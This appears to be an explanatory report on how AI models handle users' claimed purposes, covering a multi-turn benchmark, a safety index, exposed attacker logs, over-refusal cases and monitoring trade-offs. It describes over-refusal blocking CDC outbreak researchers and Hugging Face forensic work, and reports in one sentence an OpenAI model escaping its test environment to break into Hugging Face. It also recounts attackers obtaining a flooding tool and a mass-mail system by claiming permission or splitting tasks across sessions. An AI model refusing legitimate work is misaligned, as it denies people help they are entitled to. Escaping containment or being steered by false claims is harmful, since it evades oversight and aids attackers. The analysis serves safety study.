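Suppose 50 honest people ask this question for every thief. If 60% of the honest people and 20% of the thieves tell a story like this one, hearing it raises the odds that the asker is honest from 50:1 to 150:1. But if thieves learn that the story works and 90% of them start telling it, hearing it lowers the odds from 50:1 to about 33:1.

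The right answer also depends on the stakes. If helping an honest person does an amount of good $B$ and helping a thief does an amount of harm $H$, helping is worthwhile on average when the odds that the person is honest exceed $H/B$. If $H$ is 40 times $B$, the model should help at 150:1 and refuse at 33:1. For a weapon that could kill thousands, the ratio might be in the millions, and no explanation that a liar could also give would justify helping.

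### When the explanation is true

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models become more useful after an honest user explains their purpose. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that sound harmful, each paired with an innocent purpose. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media.

A language model plays the user and follows a script of conversational moves. In some moves it explains the purpose of the request, and in others it protests, rewords the request or just acknowledges the reply. Zheng and colleagues ran 5,970 of these conversations with each of 14 models, averaging four model replies per conversation.

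The usefulness score is the share of the information the honest user needed that the model supplies at some point in the conversation. Each request has about 18 pieces of such information, excluding any that could help with misuse, so a model that supplies nine of 18 scores 50%. A separate judge rates the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a conversation counts as harmful if any reply scores at least 4.

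The table shows six of the models. The first four columns of figures give the share of the needed information that the model supplied, and the last two give the share of harmful conversations.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation with explanation | Conversation without | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
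| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Every model supplied far more when the first message stated the purpose, so it had the information and had been withholding it. Thirteen of the 14 supplied even more over a conversation with explanations. Some of that gain comes from having several replies in which to cover the list, but most comes from the explanation. Conversations without an explanation had the same range of lengths, and in those the models gained only 5 to 20 percentage points over their first reply, compared with 24 to 51 points when the user explained.

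Harmful replies also became more common, but extra replies complicate this comparison too. If each of four replies had the same independent chance of being harmful as the first, 55% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's conversations would contain a harmful reply, slightly more than the 51.6% observed. The same calculation gives 33% for Qwen3-Next-80B, about half the actual figure, so something in the conversation must have made that model's later replies more likely to be harmful. Explanations were not the main cause, since its average harm score rose by 1.8 points in conversations without one and by 2.4 points in those with one.

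Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nearly 30 points in usefulness with only a small rise in harmful conversations. Since the checklist leaves out anything that could enable misuse, a perfect model could score 100% without giving any harmful replies. No model came close, but the differences between models suggest much of the harm was avoidable.

A flat refusal at the start did little to keep the rest of the conversation safe. When users gave explanations, conversations ended with average harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the first reply had supplied none, some or most of the information. Models that seem cautious in a single-turn test may therefore be no safer than others once the user gives an explanation.

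The kind of follow-up also mattered. When the user gave a plain justification, replies supplied 16.4 points more of the needed information than each model's average, and their harm score was 0.32 higher. When the user repeated the request and included its purpose, replies were about as helpful (14.9 points above average), but their harm score was 0.84 above average. When the user protested or reworded the request without adding information, usefulness was 7.1 points below average, so the models did not simply give in to insistence.

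Usefulness fell further, by about 15 or 16 points, after messages such as brief acknowledgements. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models become more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that these messages contain no request, so the model has little to answer.

Every simulated user in CarryOnBench is honest, so a model that believed every explanation would score well on usefulness. The benchmark's harm score comes closest to measuring what a liar could get with the same messages. A fuller test would include users who give false explanations, and some of their conversations would contain evidence of the lie elsewhere.

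### An index that leaves out the ambiguous cases

Another way to measure over-refusal is to use requests whose right answer does not depend on who is asking. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which takes this approach and covers 56 models, on December 1, 2026. The index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm, so a model can't do well by refusing everything that mentions a dangerous subject.

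Four of the index's five components are the company's versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

The final score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 71% of harmless ones would score 89, as would a model that refused 86% and answered 95%. A hospital and a games company might reasonably prefer different ones of these two models, so the separate rates are more useful to a buyer than the combined score.

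Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker could do with each, but a gap between a proprietary model and an open-weight one may come from the developer's filters as well as from differences in refusal training.

The index also deliberately leaves out areas where the right reply is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation, or depends heavily on context, such as data privacy. An explanation matters most in those areas. A model with a high score can therefore separate clearly harmful requests from clearly harmless ones, but the score is little evidence of how it handles the phone example. Artificial Analysis calls this version a starting point and plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks.

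### What attackers told the models

Evidence about people who do lie comes from prompt logs that some attackers accidentally exposed online. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep these logs on the user's computer, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected many of the exposed logs and described them in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026).

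The group found that the attacker usually just claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Many attackers said that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security competition or bug bounty programme. Others split the work across several sessions and files so that no single request revealed its purpose.

One user asked a model for software to flood a target with traffic until it stops working, saying it was to test a home network's defences. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the software. Later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people. The model then objected repeatedly and with growing firmness, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

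In another case, a user was building a system to send email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages, and it called the plan close to phishing. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of the service. The model completely withdrew its objection and supplied an explanation the user had not offered for why the data files carried other companies' names.

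In the second case, unlike the phone example, the file names and the user's own descriptions contradicted the claim. The model had evidence that an honest user's conversation would not have contained, but it explained the evidence away instead of asking about it. Even without a way to verify identity, training could improve this by teaching models to check new claims against everything the user has already revealed.

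The logs come from people Cisco Talos had identified as malicious, but honest security researchers make the same claims every day, so the logs can't show how often accepting such claims is a mistake. They do show that a test of only clever attacks would miss the approach these attackers used most.

### When the honest user can't get through

The opposite error occurred in 2026, when Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The CDC monitored people who might have caught the virus through a cruise ship, none of whom developed the disease, and ended its response in June (CDC, 2026).

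The account of the blocking is a single sentence that omits what the researchers asked, whether they explained who they were, and whether the model or a separate filter refused. It is also unclear how they were using Claude at all, because the CDC's parent department had told its employees to stop using it, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. The case is still a plausible example of the error, since work on an outbreak requires some of the same knowledge as work on a weapon.

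In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Next Web reports. The cloud model that Hugging Face mainly relied on then refused to analyse forensic data from the break-in. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that this delayed the company's response. Such data contains traces of the attack, so a filter that looks for signs of hacking can easily mistake the victim for the attacker.

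Developers know that they are trading the risk of refusing honest users against the risk of helping manipulative ones. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes OpenAI executives telling staff that models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The report also found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons or biological weapons, and that some had received detailed guidance.

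### Judging by the worst case

One option is to ignore the explanation and consider how much harm the answer could do if misused, so that an attacker gains nothing by lying. One reason Anthropic gives for extra caution in biology is that the effects of a viral attack could spread far beyond the first target. In the terms used earlier, $H/B$ is so large that the model should refuse even if nearly everyone who asks is honest.

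This hurts honest experts, who are the most likely to need the answer. Filters built on this principle can also block many other requests. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes Claude Fable declining a question about mitochondria, apparently by mistake. Anthropic said it had accepted this trade-off so that customers could use the model sooner, and that it was working to reduce such errors.

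A refusal may also just send people to another model. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes turning to DeepSeek for help designing a vaccine after another model declined, and asks what the safeguard achieved if a different model would answer. Attackers can switch too. Cisco's group saw one abandon a restricted model for an unrestricted one that finished the task. This objection is strongest when the alternative is equally capable. If the restricted model is much better at the dangerous part of the task, refusing still denies the attacker that better help.

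The worst case is a poor guide to whether a chat model should answer most requests. Someone who unlocks a stolen phone or misuses ordinary advice about medicines does limited harm compared with someone who releases a virus. A rule strict enough to stop everyone who might misuse an answer would make the model useless to families and carers.

### Checking identity outside the conversation

The model can't tell an honest user from a manipulative one, but a system that checks documents sometimes can. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that companies should restrict a wider range of biological information and release it only to approved users. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a similar framework for AI tools that design biological molecules, in which only responsible researchers get the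 most powerful tools.

Developers have begun to do this for chat models. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* points scientists with legitimate needs to a separate access system. It also tells users whose message a filter has blocked that they can rephrase it or add context about their purpose. That advice is sensible for someone whose harmless question set off the filter, but a liar can follow it too because, unlike the access system, it adds no information beyond what the user types.

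Such checks suit agents best, because permission for an action is often already on record somewhere. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a 2026 article from an AI consultancy, recommends that software confirm authorisation in a separate system before giving the model access to a sensitive tool. A false claim of a manager's approval, like those in *BLINDSPOT*, would then not give the model access, even if the model accepted the claim.

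The article praises a model in the attackers' logs that asked for a written description of the authorised work. Asking is better than accepting a claim of authorisation outright, and it will deter some people. But the model usually can't tell whether a document pasted into the conversation is genuine.

Verifying a user's identity also doesn't establish their purpose. A qualified virologist can have bad intentions, and an attacker can steal an approved account. Many honest users, such as people caring for an elderly parent, have no credential to show. A student or a small laboratory in a poor country may struggle to meet requirements that a large university meets easily. Other people may have good reasons not to tell an AI company who they are, for example when they ask about their own health. Verification therefore suits a small number of very dangerous capabilities much better than everyday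 ambiguous questions.

### Giving part of the answer

In the phone example, the model could explain how manufacturers handle requests from a dead owner's family, what proof they ask for, and how to look for copies of the photographs in an online account. This helps the heir a great deal but is of little use to a thief. Safe-completion training aims to produce replies like this.

It works only if some part of the answer is useful to the honest person and useless to the dishonest one. Hugging Face staff needed someone to analyse the forensic data, and general advice about responding to a break-in would not have been enough. General advice probably would not have been enough for the CDC researchers either.

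Partial answers can also combine into a harmful one. The flooding tool began as a basic version that the model treated as reasonable for testing a home network, and the user then asked for one change after another. The model therefore has to evaluate each new reply together with everything it has already provided.

### Watching the whole conversation

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can use evidence that arrives late, such as the televisions. If it also compares sessions from the same account, it can detect work that an attacker has split into innocent-looking pieces.

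Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers five cases in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, according to McPhillips in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. In one case, according to Common Dreams, researchers working through another company's platform tried to use Claude for a grant application. The proposed project involved repeatedly mutating chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Help with a grant application is an ordinary request, so the concern came from the project and from the users' efforts to hide who they were.

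However, more text may show a monitor a great deal about what someone is doing but not why. The users in all five cases had hidden their location or identity, or had suspected links to a government or military in a banned country, or both. None of this proves that they wanted a weapon, and the same experiments can serve defensive research.

Monitoring also tends to come too late, because ending a conversation or closing an account can't take back an answer. In the GAO's tests, suspending accounts did not stop the investigators from getting usable information. Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts or companies, so no single developer can see all of it. And a system that reads everyone's conversations over weeks reduces privacy for honest users too.

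Then there are false alarms. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a monitor catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest users. Out of 10,000 accounts, it will flag about ten honest ones and, on average, 0.9 belonging to attackers. The chance that a flagged account belongs to an attacker is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+10}\approx 8\%$$

Closing every flagged account would punish about eleven honest users for each attacker it stopped. If the developer instead has a person review flagged accounts or asks their owners for identification, most of those honest users can keep their accounts, and only about one account in a thousand has to go through these slow, intrusive checks.
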